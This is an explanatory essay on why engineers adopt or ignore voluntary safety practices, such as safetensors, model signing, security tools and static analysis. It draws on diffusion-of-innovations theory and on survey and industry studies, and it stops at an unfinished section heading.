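# How safety practices spread among machine-learning engineers when no one requires them

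## Why tools that prevent harm are hard to sell

Safety practices in machine learning are the tools and routines that engineers use to make a system less likely to cause harm. They range from software that scans code for faults to tests of whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Laws and company rules require some of them. Engineers choose whether to adopt the others, and their choice may have little to do with how much harm a practice would prevent. Social scientists have studied such decisions since the 1940s, first among farmers. Software researchers later borrowed their theory to explain why programmers adopt one language or security tool and ignore another.

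Two ways of protecting model files, the safetensors format and signing, have had very different results. Engineers share trained models as files on public hubs, the largest of which is Hugging Face. For years most of those files used formats based on pickle, Python's built-in method of saving an object. A pickle file can contain instructions that run as soon as someone loads it, so an attacker who tampers with a popular model can run code on the computers of the people who download it. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a planted command that deletes every file on the machine. In September 2022 Hugging Face released safetensors, a format that holds only numbers and a short description of them, so it cannot carry a command. It also loads faster. Signing protects against a related attack, in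 which someone swaps the file after it is uploaded. The engineer attaches a cryptographic mark to the upload, and the mark no longer matches if the file is swapped.

By 2026, safetensors was the default format for distributing models on the Hugging Face hub, and tens of thousands of models used it (Hugging Face, *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*). Signing remained rare. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) counted 2.02 million commits (recorded changes to a project) on Hugging Face in 2023. About 1,240 of them were signed, and only 296 of those signatures were valid. Large suppliers have since begun to sign. The chipmaker NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue, but checking those signatures on download was still manual in July 2026 (*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, 2026).

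Estimates of how widely safetensors is used depend on which models are counted. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a survey of some two million models, put its share at only 6.6% of those released with weights, the numbers a model learns in training. *PickleBall* (2025) looked at repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that 21% offered only pickle files. *DITTO* (2026) applied a similar popularity threshold to repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based files of any kind in 9.3%. Most models that are both new and popular therefore avoid pickle, but many older repositories keep a pickle copy beside the safe one, and downloads from such repositories were still rising in 2025.

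Faster loading may be only part of the reason safetensors spread. One developer quoted by Casey and colleagues told others that the point of the format was "not so much in the 'precaution'" as in faster loading, but a single comment is weak evidence of motive. Hugging Face had also built a tool that automatically converts a model and proposes the new file to its owner. In a sample of older repositories, 95.7% of the commits that added safetensors files merged one of these conversions, though across the whole hub, owners neither accepted nor rejected 83.5% of the tool's proposals. Safetensors therefore had speed, a default and a conversion tool in its favor, while signing on Hugging Face had none of these. This comparison doesn't show how much of a safety practice's spread comes from its usefulness to engineers, how much comes from the people who set defaults and rules, or which practices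 will spread by neither route.

### Who decides, and about what

A small number of researchers at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train frontier models, the most capable systems of their time. They can inspect a model's internal workings and change how it learns. Far more engineers build products on models that somebody else trained, such as help desk assistants, coding tools and search engines for contracts. Most of these engineers use the model through a paid API that takes in and returns text, so they can test what the model does but can't inspect its internal workings unless they switch to one with downloadable weights.

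Neither group chooses its tools alone. Managers decide how a team may spend its time. Platform teams maintain the shared infrastructure (the code host, the build system, the model hub) and set its defaults. Hugging Face's staff set a default for much of the field when they made safetensors the standard format.

The practices that matter most for AI systems are evaluation and interpretability. An evaluation is a repeatable test of how a system behaves. A quality evaluation checks whether the system does what its product needs, such as quoting the correct refund policy. A safety evaluation checks whether the system can or will cause serious harm, such as helping a user break into a power company's network. Interpretability covers methods for finding out what a model's internal computation represents or does. One of the simpler methods is a probe, a small classifier that detects a property of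 the input or output by reading the model's activations, the numbers it produces internally while processing a text.

A default applies unless the user opts out. A mandate is a requirement from an employer, a platform or a government, with a consequence for not complying. Both have been used for software signing. The Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public store of Python software, made signatures optional for many years. Schorlemmer and colleagues found that about 1.2% of the files uploaded between 2015 and 2023 had one. PyPI then announced that it would ignore new signatures (PyPI 2023). It later introduced a different kind of signed record, which projects using its standard automated publishing route produce without the maintainer changing anything. Sigstore, the open-source project behind the signing method, reported early on that just over 5% of the top 360 projects had adopted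 it. Maven Central, the equivalent store for Java, requires signatures, and 97.1% of its files had them in 2023.

### Rogers on why new practices spread

The standard theory of how new practices spread comes from *Diffusion of Innovations*, by the sociologist Everett Rogers (2003; first published in 1962). Rogers defines diffusion as the process by which news of an innovation travels through certain channels, over time, among the members of a social system. An innovation only has to seem new to the person deciding whether to adopt it. Rogers attributes differences in how fast innovations spread largely to five of their qualities, as potential adopters see them.

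Relative advantage is how much better the innovation seems than whatever it replaces. Money, convenience and standing among one's peers all count towards it. Users of safetensors could measure its speed advantage themselves. Compatibility is how well the innovation fits what adopters already value, know and need. A type checker, which enforces rules about the kinds of value each part of a program may hold, fits an old codebase better if it accepts files that don't have type labels yet. Complexity is how hard the innovation is to understand and use. Signing is very complex because the signer has to create a pair of cryptographic keys, publish one, guard the other and replace both before they expire. Schorlemmer and colleagues found that problems with public keys accounted for more than 99% of signing failures on Maven Central in 2023.

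Trialability is the chance to experiment on a small scale first. An engineer can point a static analysis tool, which searches code for likely faults without running it, at a single folder for an afternoon and then delete it. Observability is how easily other people can see the results. When an automated test suite puts a green tick beside every proposed change, the whole team sees it, whereas an engineer who quietly reads through the training data for errors leaves no trace that a colleague would notice. (People who operate AI systems also use "observability" for the logging of what a system does. "Tracing" is the better word for that.)

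Rogers considered relative advantage and compatibility the most important of the five attributes. *Understanding Diffusion of Innovations*, a guide for practitioners, attributes to him the estimate that the five together account for 49 to 87 percent of the variation in adoption. That range does not necessarily apply to software. Rogers acknowledged in the 1983 edition of *Diffusion of Innovations* that most respondents in the studies of relative advantage were U.S. commercial farmers considering innovations that would make them money.

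### Preventive innovations

The same edition defines a preventive innovation as a new idea that a person adopts to avoid an unwanted event that may or may not happen. Its examples include seat belts, insurance, vaccination and soil conservation, and Rogers adds burglar alarms and low-salt diets in *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (2010). These innovations spread slowly for several related reasons. The reward is uncertain, because the event might never have happened anyway. The reward also comes late, as Rogers stresses in *Diffusion of preventive innovations* (2002), because people must act now to avoid a condition that lies some way off. Finally, success is nearly invisible, since a driver who never needed a seat belt has no benefit to show the neighbours.

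People can approve of a preventive measure and still not adopt it. Rogers reports surveys in India and Pakistan in which 80 percent or more of parents knew about family planning methods and favoured them, but only 15 or 20 percent had adopted any. On his account, poor access and fear of side effects presumably explain part of that gap. Proof that a measure works does not ensure its adoption either. In 1601 an English captain, James Lancaster, gave lemon juice to the sailors on one of his four ships. They stayed healthy, while 110 of the 278 men on the other three had died of scurvy by the halfway point of the voyage. The British Navy did not adopt citrus until 1795, though it readily accepted new ships and guns in the meantime. Rogers blames rival remedies and the modest reputation of James Lind, the naval physician who repeated the experiment in 1747, so the delay was partly due to a failure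 of persuasion as well as the weak appeal of prevention.

Witschey, Zielinska and colleagues (2015) applied the idea to software in *Quantifying Developers' Adoption of Security Tools*. The benefit of a security tool, they point out, tends to be that something bad doesn't happen. They open with a flaw in the X server, a widely used component that draws windows on the screen. A programmer introduced the flaw in 1991, and developers found it in 2014 with a free static analysis tool called cppcheck. On some systems, the flaw could have given an ordinary user full control of the machine. Several tools older than cppcheck could have caught it, but it seems nobody had run them on that code. Witschey and colleagues also surveyed developers and found that seeing colleagues use security tools predicted a developer's own use better than believing security was important.

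Rogers did describe one way that approval turns into action, which he called a cue-to-action. This is an event that leads a person who already favours an idea to adopt it, as a pregnancy scare does with contraception. The software equivalent would be a famous attack. Schorlemmer and colleagues looked for such an effect on signing after the 2019 breach of Docker Hub, a store of packaged applications, and after the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which intruders hid malicious code in a trusted software update. They found no statistically significant change in how often maintainers signed after either attack. They had to leave Hugging Face out of these tests because it had so few signatures. The result suggests that bad news alone does little to persuade people to adopt a practice. It does not refute Rogers, because his examples are scares that people have had themselves, and a breach at another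 company may not feel like one.

There is less evidence outside medicine that prevention is a separate obstacle to adoption. According to *Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations*, a study of solar panels in Finland, most research on this quality concerns health, and only a handful of studies cover other fields, including information security.

### A rule for one engineer's choice

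A simpler theory than Rogers's is common in research on workplace software. The technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis developed in the 1980s, predicts use from perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use: whether people think a system will help them do their job, and how much effort they expect it to take. For a preventive tool the word "useful" hides a difficulty, since most of the use may be to someone else. A small inequality separates the two. It is an illustration and not an established law. An engineer adopts a tool when

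b + s × Δp × L > c

Here b is the immediate engineering benefit, such as less debugging or faster review. Δp is how much the tool reduces the chance of a failure, L is the total loss the failure would cause to everyone affected, and s is the share of that loss that falls on the person deciding whether to use the tool. Friction, c, is the time, effort and interruption involved in using the tool, including setup, learning and false alarms.

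Suppose a tool lowers the chance of a serious failure by one percentage point a month (Δp = 0.01), and such a failure would use up 2,000 hours of work across the company, its customers and anyone else affected. The tool then saves an expected 0.01 × 2,000, or 20 hours a month. Using it takes the engineer 4 hours a month, so the net gain for everyone together is 16 hours. But the engineer would bear only a twentieth of the damage (s = 0.05), and so gets back 1 of the 20 hours saved and loses 3 hours a month overall. For an engineer who counts only their own time, adopting the tool makes sense only if it also has an immediate benefit worth more than 3 hours a month.

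Less friction, a penalty for refusing, or a different decision-maker could also change the answer. If a platform team takes over the setup and leaves half an hour of friction a month, the engineer's one hour at stake is enough to justify the tool, even with no immediate benefit. A good default does roughly the same. A mandate adds a penalty for refusing, and the engineer would adopt the tool to avoid any penalty they value at more than 3 hours a month. A manager whose company would bear half the damage has 10 hours a month at stake against the same 4 hours of friction, and should want the tool even if the engineers get nothing from it. Where b and s are both close to zero, as they may be for a test of whether a model could help a stranger do serious harm, almost any friction is enough to stop voluntary adoption.

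In practice, engineers do not know Δp, and it is hard to estimate from experience. If a tool cuts the monthly chance of failure from 2% to 1%, about 78% of teams without it would see no failure over a year, compared with about 89% of teams with it. Most people in both groups would report that nothing went wrong, so an engineer comparing notes with a few friends could easily conclude that the tool does nothing. But the tool adds 4 hours of friction every month.

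The rule also counts an hour saved next year the same as an hour saved today, which overstates the appeal of preventive tools if Rogers is right about delayed rewards. It ignores conscience, although an engineer who cares about the customers will act as if s were larger than their actual share of the loss. And it treats the engineer as deciding alone, although the approval of colleagues can itself be a benefit.

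## What predicts whether developers use security tools

An engineer might adopt a preventive tool for several reasons, including an immediate benefit, fear of the loss it guards against, the example of colleagues or an instruction from a boss. Witschey and colleagues used a survey to find out which of these factors are associated with actual use of security tools, software that helps developers find and fix flaws an attacker could exploit. To their knowledge, no one had quantified this before.

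Members of the team had already interviewed 42 professional developers. Some did not use security tools because they thought security was unimportant for software that only trusted people with a login would use. Others felt that a tool wasn't worth the time it took to install and configure, and one complained that a complex interface made simple tasks "a nightmare". The team could not rank these reasons from the interviews, so a manager who read the results could not tell whether to look for an easier tool or write a company standard.

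### Two groups of respondents

In the first round of the survey, the team asked developers at 14 companies how strongly they agreed with statements about security tools, on a five-point scale. Each developer saw only half of the statements, to keep the survey short. Of the 194 who described their use of security tools, 130 never or almost never used them, 48 used them occasionally and 16 usually did. These figures cannot be used to estimate how common the tools are, because the team recruited developers through its own contacts. After correcting for the false positives that come from running many tests, the team found that answers to 39 of the 70 questions it tested correlated with tool use.

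To get more users to compare with the many non-users, the team sent the 39 statements to five mailing lists for users of security tools and offered a $15 gift card to the first 50 participants from each list. The gift cards seem to have attracted bots. The team threw out 313 responses that had taken less than five minutes and kept 61, of which 59 came from users. They then pooled the two rounds.

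Of the 123 users in the pooled sample, 59 came from the mailing lists, while 130 of the 132 non-users came from the companies. A difference between people on a security tool's mailing list and ordinary employees could therefore look like a difference between users and non-users. People on such lists presumably look for information about security tools more than most developers do and see more of what others do with them, and both were among the strongest predictors of use. The associations cannot come entirely from the mailing lists, because all 39 statements had already correlated with use among the company developers. But the lists may have exaggerated some associations, and the second round had only two non-users, so it could not serve as an independent check.

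### What the odds ratios mean

For each statement, Witschey and colleagues ran a separate logistic regression to estimate how a developer's odds of using security tools at all varied with how strongly they agreed with the statement. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of developers use the tools, the odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds differ when agreement rises by one step, for example from "agree" to "strongly agree".

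The largest odds ratio, 4.46, belonged to the statement "I have seen what others do using security tools". Starting from 20% adoption, one more step of agreement goes with odds of

0.25 × 4.46 = 1.115

and so with adoption of 1.115 / (1 + 1.115), or about 53%. For "I work on software for which security is very important", the odds ratio was 1.49. One step on that statement goes with odds of about 0.37, or 27% adoption. An odds ratio of 4.46 does not mean that developers are 4.46 times as likely to use the tools, since 53% is less than three times 20%. Two steps multiply the odds by 4.46 twice, which corresponds to about 83%.

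The table gives 11 of the 39 results. The 20% starting point is only an illustration. The last column comes from a model that includes all the statements together.

| Statement, in brief | Odds ratio alone | Adoption one step up from 20% | Odds ratio in combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has seen what others do with security tools | 4.46 | 53% | 3.69 |
| Superiors expect use | 4.37 | 52% | dropped |
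| The tools are cost-effective | 3.95 | 50% | dropped |
| Actively seeks information about the tools | 3.70 | 48% | 2.37 |
| The tools make the job easier | 3.62 | 48% | 2.91 |
| The tools make work faster | 3.21 | 45% | dropped |
| Knows how to try out the tools | 3.18 | 44% | dropped |
| Tools analyze own software at build or test | 2.97 | 43% | 2.67 |
| Employer often holds software security training | 2.64 | 40% | 1.90 |
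| Often learns about the tools from managers | 2.41 | 38% | 1.86 |
| Works on software where security is very important | 1.49 | 27% | dropped |

Of the 38 statements associated with more use, the weakest predictor was that insecure software would cause problems for customers and users, at 1.46. Embarrassment at having written insecure software was only slightly stronger, at 1.68. In the inequality given earlier, harm to customers is part of L, the total loss from a failure, while easier and faster work is part of b, the immediate benefit. If most developers bear only a small share of the loss, b should predict use better than L, as it did in this sample.

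These are associations, and using the tools probably caused some of the answers that appear to predict use. Users were more likely than non-users to agree that the internal workings of security tools are complex (1.88). They probably learned this by using the tools, since complexity is unlikely to have attracted them. Similarly, a developer whose employer installed a scanner last year now knows how to try one out, and may have noticed that it saves time. Non-users could only guess at the benefit, so the survey asked them whether the tools "would make" their job easier. The survey also relied on self-reported use, without checking it against logs.

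The gap between 4.46 for colleagues' example and 4.37 for superiors' expectations is far too small to show that colleagues' example is the stronger predictor, given that only about 140 people responded to each statement. Witschey and colleagues also found that superiors' expectations account for slightly more of the variation in use, 0.36 against 0.35. Dark Reading's *What Drives A Developer To Use Security Tools* (2015) nevertheless reported that developers are most likely to scan their code if their peers do.

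### All the predictors together

Many of the statements overlap. A company that cares about security may train its developers, install tools for them and expect them to use them, so three separate regressions could count the same fact three times. Witschey and colleagues therefore put all 39 statements into one model, along with each person's role and experience. They then removed predictors one at a time as long as this improved the balance between the model's fit and its simplicity. Twelve statements and the developer's role remained. Seven of these statements were statistically significant, and six of those were associated with more tool use.

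The importance of security dropped out of the model, which is consistent with its weak association with tool use when considered alone. Superiors' expectations also dropped out, but they may still affect tool use. A boss who expects developers to use security tools can also have the tools built into the testing system, arrange training and talk about the tools at work. These three predictors stayed in the model and make up half of its six positive predictors. The belief that the tools make the job easier also stayed, at 2.91. This suggests that the link between that belief and tool use is not just a by-product of working for a security-minded employer, although the survey could measure an employer's attitude only to a limited extent.

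One of the six predictors is nearly circular. The survey counted developers as regular users if security tools automatically analyzed their code whenever they checked it in or built it, and the predictor was whether they agreed that tools analyze their software at build or test. Under this definition, some "users" may never have chosen a tool, because a platform team could have added a scanner to the build system without asking them.

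The seventh significant predictor was how easy developers found it to observe others using the tools. Taken alone, it went with more use (3.36), but in the combined model it went with much less (0.34). Witschey and colleagues suggest that people who had to overcome obstacles to discover a tool may be more likely to adopt it. They also suggest that the negative effect may come from how they handled missing answers. Each company developer had seen only half of the statements, so the team filled the gaps with the median answer. When they reran the model with only the two statements about observing others and only real answers, the negative effect shrank and was no longer significant, while having seen what others do still predicted use.

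The combined model predicts tool use fairly well within this sample. In a test that repeatedly held back a tenth of the data, 79.4% of the developers it classed as users were users, and it identified 73.4% of all users. These figures are probably slightly too high, because the team had already used the full data to choose the predictors.

### When the employer expects it

An employer's expectation is the second-strongest of the study's 39 predictors, and in the earlier interviews, every developer whose employer required security tools used them. The low score for security's importance therefore doesn't imply that companies should persuade developers of a tool's benefits instead of requiring it. Witschey and colleagues advise organizations to prescribe the tools first and then reward developers for secure software.

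Witschey and colleagues contrast the developers' compliance with the behavior of hospital staff, who often work around rules requiring them to scan barcodes on patients and drugs, even though a mistake can kill. The researchers think developers may comply because they believe security tools help them do their jobs. The survey is consistent with this, but its results would look much the same if developers first used the tools because they had to and came to like them later. Distinguishing between these explanations would take a study that followed developers from before a requirement to some time after it.

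An expectation is also weaker than a mandate, and the statement about superiors mentioned no consequence for not complying. Formal measures predicted use less well than the expectation did, with odds ratios of 1.78 for explicit organizational security standards and 1.84 for rewards from superiors. A written standard that no manager mentions may have little effect on use. Developers at the companies trusted a manager's information about security tools as much as another developer's, though this may be because some of them had heard about the survey from their manager.

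*Predicting Acceptance of Software Process Improvement* (Umarji and Seaman, 2005) uses psychologists' distinction between a descriptive norm, which is what the people around you do, and an injunctive norm, which is what they want you to do. Of the two social influences at the top of the table, having seen others use security tools is close to a descriptive norm, and a superior's expectation is an injunctive one. The two often go together at work, because when a boss expects everyone on a team to run a scanner, many of them will.

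Research on methodologies, the standard procedures a company's developers follow when building software, gives a less favorable picture of mandates. In *Explaining software developer acceptance of methodologies*, Riemenschneider, Hardgrave and Davis (2002) studied 128 developers in a large organization that was introducing one. According to the University of Arkansas press release *Resistance Is Futile*, these developers had previously worked without a prescribed process. They had six weeks of training, received a written instruction to start using the methodology, and filled in a questionnaire six weeks later. Developers intended to use it more if they found it useful, if it suited the way they already worked, if their coworkers and supervisors thought well of it, and if they felt the organization required it.

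A year later, the team compared the strength of these influences, apparently using data from the same 128 developers. In *Investigating Determinants of Software Developers' Intentions to Follow Methodologies*, Hardgrave, Davis and Riemenschneider (2003) found that the mandate had a significant effect, but the weakest of the four. They concluded that a mandate is not enough to guarantee sustained use.

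The setting probably made the mandate look weaker than it would elsewhere. Everyone in the study had received the same instruction, so the researchers could compare developers by how seriously they took it, but couldn't compare those with a requirement to those without one. Witschey and colleagues' respondents came from many workplaces, where expectations presumably differed much more. The instruction also came with no stated reward or punishment. The researchers suggest this may have weakened it, according to a second press release, the University of Arkansas' *Don't Tell Me What To Do!*. By the definition used here, the instruction was an expectation, not a mandate. Both methodology papers also measured what developers intended to do, which is not always what people do.

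Hardgrave's explanation of why developers resist is close to the inequality in the previous section. A methodology may make a company more productive in the long run while slowing down each developer in the short run. If the company pays developers for individual output, they lose by adopting it. "Positive consequences for the organization cannot offset negative consequences for the individual," Hardgrave said in the University of Arkansas release. A company can fix this by changing what it pays for, while keeping the methodology the same.

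Huisman tested 14 factors in *Factors that affect the use and acceptance of systems development methodologies*. Relative advantage, compatibility, the chance to try a methodology out, and support from managers and fellow developers all had a significant influence on its use.

### Choosing a programming language

Some programming languages can also prevent whole classes of mistakes, but changing languages is much harder for a team than dropping a scanner. Meyerovich and Rabkin (2013), in *Empirical Analysis of Programming Language Adoption*, asked 1,679 programmers how much each of 14 factors had influenced their choice of language for their latest project. The availability of open source libraries ranked first, and more than 60% called it a medium or strong influence. The next four were existing code, the group's current language, the programmer's familiarity with a language, and the team's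 familiarity with it. Safety and correctness ranked tenth.

Programmers gave the most weight to what they already had and knew. Speed of development ranked only eighth, so a preference for speed over safety doesn't fully explain their choices. Respondents at companies with over 100 employees gave more weight to both correctness and existing code. Most respondents were volunteers who came from technology websites such as Slashdot, so they were probably more interested in languages than the average programmer.

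Records of what programmers did support the same conclusion. Meyerovich and Rabkin analyzed more than 200,000 projects on SourceForge, then a major host for open source software, and found that a language's overall popularity and a developer's previous language together predicted over 75% of choices. A new language therefore starts at a disadvantage, even if it prevents more errors.

Programmers may also value a preventive feature for reasons other than prevention. Among 96 professional developers taking an online course, only 8% agreed that most of the value of static types, which a tool checks before the program runs, lies in finding bugs, while 45% thought that using types makes code more readable and 44% thought it makes code safer. More of them saw the value of unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of a program, than of static types (62% against 36%). The course taught web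 development in Ruby, a language that appeals to people who prefer to work without static types, so static types are probably more popular among programmers in general than in this group.

*Socio-PLT* (Meyerovich and Rabkin, 2012), an earlier paper by the same researchers, compares the problem with public health. Programmers cannot directly or immediately see the benefits of many language features, so the paper suggests that language designers learn from campaigns for clean water and safe sex. It also discusses a formula used by the language designer Erik Meijer, in which the chance of adoption depends on the perceived crisis divided by the perceived pain of adopting. Meijer thinks language researchers have neglected the pain, and that programmers reject their inventions because learning new concepts and connecting old code is too painful.

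## Static analysis: false alarms and the moment a warning arrives

A developer who installs a static analysis tool still has to decide whether to act on each warning. One such warning concerned OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Infer, Facebook's analyzer, reported that a variable could be null (empty) when the program read from it, which would normally cause a crash. The null value came from a function several calls away, and Infer's explanation had 61 steps. The engineers who run Infer write in *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* that they reported this and 14 other faults to OpenSSL, whose developers fixed them all.

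Developers never act on many warnings. A developer has to see the warning, understand it, believe it, think the fault worth fixing, and then find a fix that breaks nothing else. People drop out at each step, and after enough wasted effort they stop looking at the tool's output.

### Why developers avoid tools they find useful

For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013) interviewed 20 developers, of whom 16 were professionals at a large company and four were graduate students who had worked in industry. The researchers also watched most of them use a tool while thinking aloud. All 20 thought such tools were beneficial, but nearly all had complaints serious enough to put people off using them.

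Nineteen participants said that tools explained their results badly. They could not tell from a warning why the code was a problem or what they should have written instead. Seventeen had trouble with settings. Many wanted to set aside a single warning temporarily, but the tools often made them turn off the check, and one developer was afraid of forgetting to turn it back on. Fifteen complained that the tools interrupted their work. FindBugs, a popular free analyzer for Java, listed its results in a separate view of the editor, and several participants found it painful to switch back and forth. "If it disrupts your flow, you're not gonna use it," one of them said. Fourteen disliked the output, including the false alarms and the large number of warnings.

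False alarms are the best-known complaint about static analysis, yet more of these developers complained about poor explanations. The counts don't show which problem matters more, because they record who raised a complaint, not who gave up a tool because of it. All of the developers had used such tools before, so the interviews provide no evidence about developers who have never heard of them.

The participants used the tools mostly for practical reasons. Seven valued the help with teamwork, such as keeping to a common coding style, and five liked not having to search for bugs by hand. Three used a tool because their editor already included one. Do, Wright and Ali (2020), in *Why Do Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools?*, focused on such motives and on what developers look for when they decide which warnings to deal with. They concluded that tools should take the developer's knowledge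 into account when recommending warnings. Knowledge does seem to matter at this step. Tahaei, Vaniea and colleagues (2021), in *Security Notifications in Static Analysis Tools*, found that developers answered questions about security warnings more accurately if they had more experience or thought the vulnerability was more severe.

### What a false alarm costs

A tool's precision is the share of its warnings that point to a real fault. Checking a warning, or triage, takes time whether or not the fault is real. If each check takes t minutes and the precision is p, a developer checks 1/p warnings on average to find one real fault, so

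triage time per real fault = t / p

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study of software at the Chinese technology company Tencent, estimates that manually inspecting a warning takes 10 to 20 minutes.

| Precision | Warnings checked per real fault | Time at 10 minutes each | Time at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 11 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 50% | 2 | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
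| 20% | 5 | 50 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 5% | 20 | 200 minutes | 400 minutes |

If each warning takes 10 minutes to check, a drop in precision (the share of warnings that identify real faults) from 90% to 50% adds about 9 minutes of checking for each fault found. A drop from 50% to 5% adds three hours.

Whether that is too much depends, as in the earlier inequality, on how much time catching the fault saves and whose time it is. Triage is worth the time when p × V > t, where V is the time saved. If catching a null variable early saves the developer an hour of debugging, the developer gains from the tool at any precision above 10/60, or about 17%. If the fault is a security hole that would take up 100 hours of the company's and its customers' time, the developer, company and customers together gain at any precision above 10/6,000, or about 0.17%.

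The formula assumes that people check every warning with the same care. Few people would after 20 false alarms in a row, so with a noisy tool they probably spend less time on warnings and miss more real faults than the formula predicts. The same formula applies to other detectors, including a probe that monitors an AI system.

### The overnight list and the code review

Facebook's engineers first ran Infer once a night over all of the company's Android code. They reviewed the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers they thought could best resolve them. The developers acted on almost none. The team believed that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false. If each warning took 10 minutes to check, developers would have spent about 12 minutes on triage for each real fault, so false alarms alone are unlikely to explain why they acted on so few.

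The team then set Infer to comment during code review, when a colleague reads a proposed change before it is added to the main code. The fix rate rose to over 70%. Facebook reported a fix rate of around 80% when it released the tool publicly in 2015.

Developers at the company were not surprised, and gave two explanations. The first was that someone who gets a warning about one piece of code while working on another has to set aside their current work and recall the other code, which is slow and disruptive. During a review, they are already thinking about the code in question. The second was that the person who wrote a faulty line on the overnight list might have left the company, and whoever inherited the warning might have no other reason to touch that code. A comment that arrives an hour into a review may come after the developer's attention has moved on, so the team aims for Infer to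 finish in 15 to 20 minutes on average.

The same analysis produced different kinds of findings in the two settings. In code review, Infer normally reports only issues that the change introduces, while the overnight run covered faults that had been in the app for some time. An old fault has already survived testing and daily use, so it is less likely to matter. The author of a change also knows that the reviewer can see the warning. The jump from near zero to 70% therefore reflects newer faults, clearer ownership and some social pressure as well as better timing, and the comparison can't separate these effects. The comparison also rests on very few overnight warnings.

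*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes much the same experience with FindBugs. In 2006 a team began running it every night and putting the results on a dashboard, which few engineers visited. The team next sorted the warnings by hand and filed reports on the important ones. During a special week in May 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings and fixed 640, or about one in six. Many of the warnings described real bugs that were not important enough to fix. The team then posted warnings as comments in code review, but users lost confidence in the tool because of false alarms. Individual engineers could also filter the results, so colleagues saw different warnings for the same code. Google stopped posting the comments in 2011. Moving warnings into code review was evidently not enough to overcome users' distrust,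 and by 2014 only 35 Google developers ran FindBugs from the command line, 20 of them just once.

More frequent use does not always lead to more fixing. *IDE Support for Cloud-Based Static Analyses* describes a test of a prototype that let developers run an Amazon security scanner from inside their editor. Developers scanned their code three times as often, but the test found no statistically significant improvement in how well they fixed it.

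### A false alarm is whatever developers ignore

Google's next system, Tricorder, runs many analyzers on each proposed change and posts the results in code review. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) defines an "effective false positive" as any report that the user chooses not to act on. This definition counts a correct warning as a false alarm if the developer misunderstands it and moves on, but excludes an incorrect warning that leads the developer to make the code more readable.

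The definition gives the people who write the checks a reason to care about wording. One check looked for misuse of a text-formatting function, and about once a week somebody complained that it was wrong, though it was right every time. The function accepted only one kind of placeholder, and the developers were using others. Once the team explained this in the message, the complaints stopped. A quality evaluation that reports a failure without any clue to its cause has a similar weakness.

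Google shows a check's results in code review only if its effective false positive rate is below 10%, a limit that was at first somewhat arbitrary, according to the 2018 article. Other checks run in the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can execute. These checks produce errors because developers ignored compiler warnings. A compiler error stops all work on the code, so Google allows these checks no effective false positives. Before turning one on, the team corrects every existing instance of the fault across the company's code.

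To find out which checks annoy people, Tricorder puts buttons beside each comment. A reviewer can click "Please fix" to ask the author for a correction, and either of them can click "Not useful". If the analyzer has proposed a correction, the author can apply it with a click. The team then calculates

not-useful rate = not useful / (not useful + please fix + apply fix)

In 2015 the team put an analyzer on probation when its "Not useful" rate reached 10% and might switch it off above 25%. By 2018 it was disabling analyzers above 10% until their authors had improved them. Each day at that time, developers clicked "Not useful" 250 times and "Please fix" more than 5,000 times, and applied about 3,000 automatic fixes. "Not useful" clicks therefore made up about 3% of these responses (250 / 8,250).

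The 3% figure misses some effective false positives, because a developer can ignore a comment without clicking anything. Developers also fixed some problems without clicking, which makes the figure too high. On an average day in 2015, Tricorder generated about 93,000 findings and received 716 requests to fix one and 48 complaints. Most of the findings concerned lines that the author hadn't changed, so reviewers never saw them, and Google could not measure how many of the others they did see. Sadowski and colleagues call the clicks an imperfect measure of quality but a good signal of "developer annoyance", and the 3% is best read as a measure of annoyance too.

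The automatic fixes address the difficulty mentioned most often in the earlier interviews, which was missing or poor fixes. Facebook built a similar tool, *Getafix*, which learns from engineers' past corrections and proposes fixes for Infer's findings, which an engineer then approves. Some of the developers Johnson and colleagues interviewed would still want to inspect each change first. One had needed to redo automatic corrections by hand, and another worried that a fix might change what the program does.

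Google's managers typically do not require engineers to use static analysis, and according to the 2018 article, engineers choose to fix thousands of problems a day. But the tools run by default, and reviewers usually withhold approval until the engineer has dealt with every comment, including the automated ones. An engineer can refuse to fix a warning, but may have to explain why to a reviewer who can hold up the change.

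### Who changes the settings, and what projects enforce

At Google, a central team limits false alarms for everybody, but developers who have to do this themselves mostly don't. For *How Developers Engage with Static Analysis Tools in Different Contexts*, Vassallo, Panichella and colleagues (2020) surveyed 56 developers, about two-thirds of them from industry, and interviewed 11 more. Of those surveyed, 56% configured their tools only at the start of a project and 16% never did.

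Respondents divided their use of the tools fairly evenly among the editor (31%), code review (29%) and continuous integration (37%), the automated system that builds and tests each change. Most paid attention to different kinds of warning in each place, mainly style in code review and error handling in continuous integration. Yet 78% used the same settings everywhere, so they had to pick out the relevant warnings themselves when the tool could have done it. Some said that adjusting the settings took too much time, and others wanted to see from the start every warning that the finished code would be checked for.

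Vassallo and colleagues also inspected 176 of the most popular open-source projects in four programming languages. Two-thirds had set up at least one static analysis tool, but only 37% required people to use one on new contributions. Among the quarter of projects with the most GitHub stars, 66% had this requirement, compared with 18% of the quarter with the fewest. This may be because popular projects get more contributions from strangers and have more to gain from checking them automatically.

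Most of these requirements had little to do with preventing harm. Of the 58 projects that specified which checks they wanted, 88% asked only for style checks, such as for consistent spacing and indentation. Only one asked contributors to check for bugs and vulnerabilities. At Google in 2015, style also accounted for 416 of the 716 daily requests to fix a finding. Style warnings are seldom wrong and take moments to fix, so they easily get past every step that stops warnings about rare security holes.

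### Faults that a quiet tool misses

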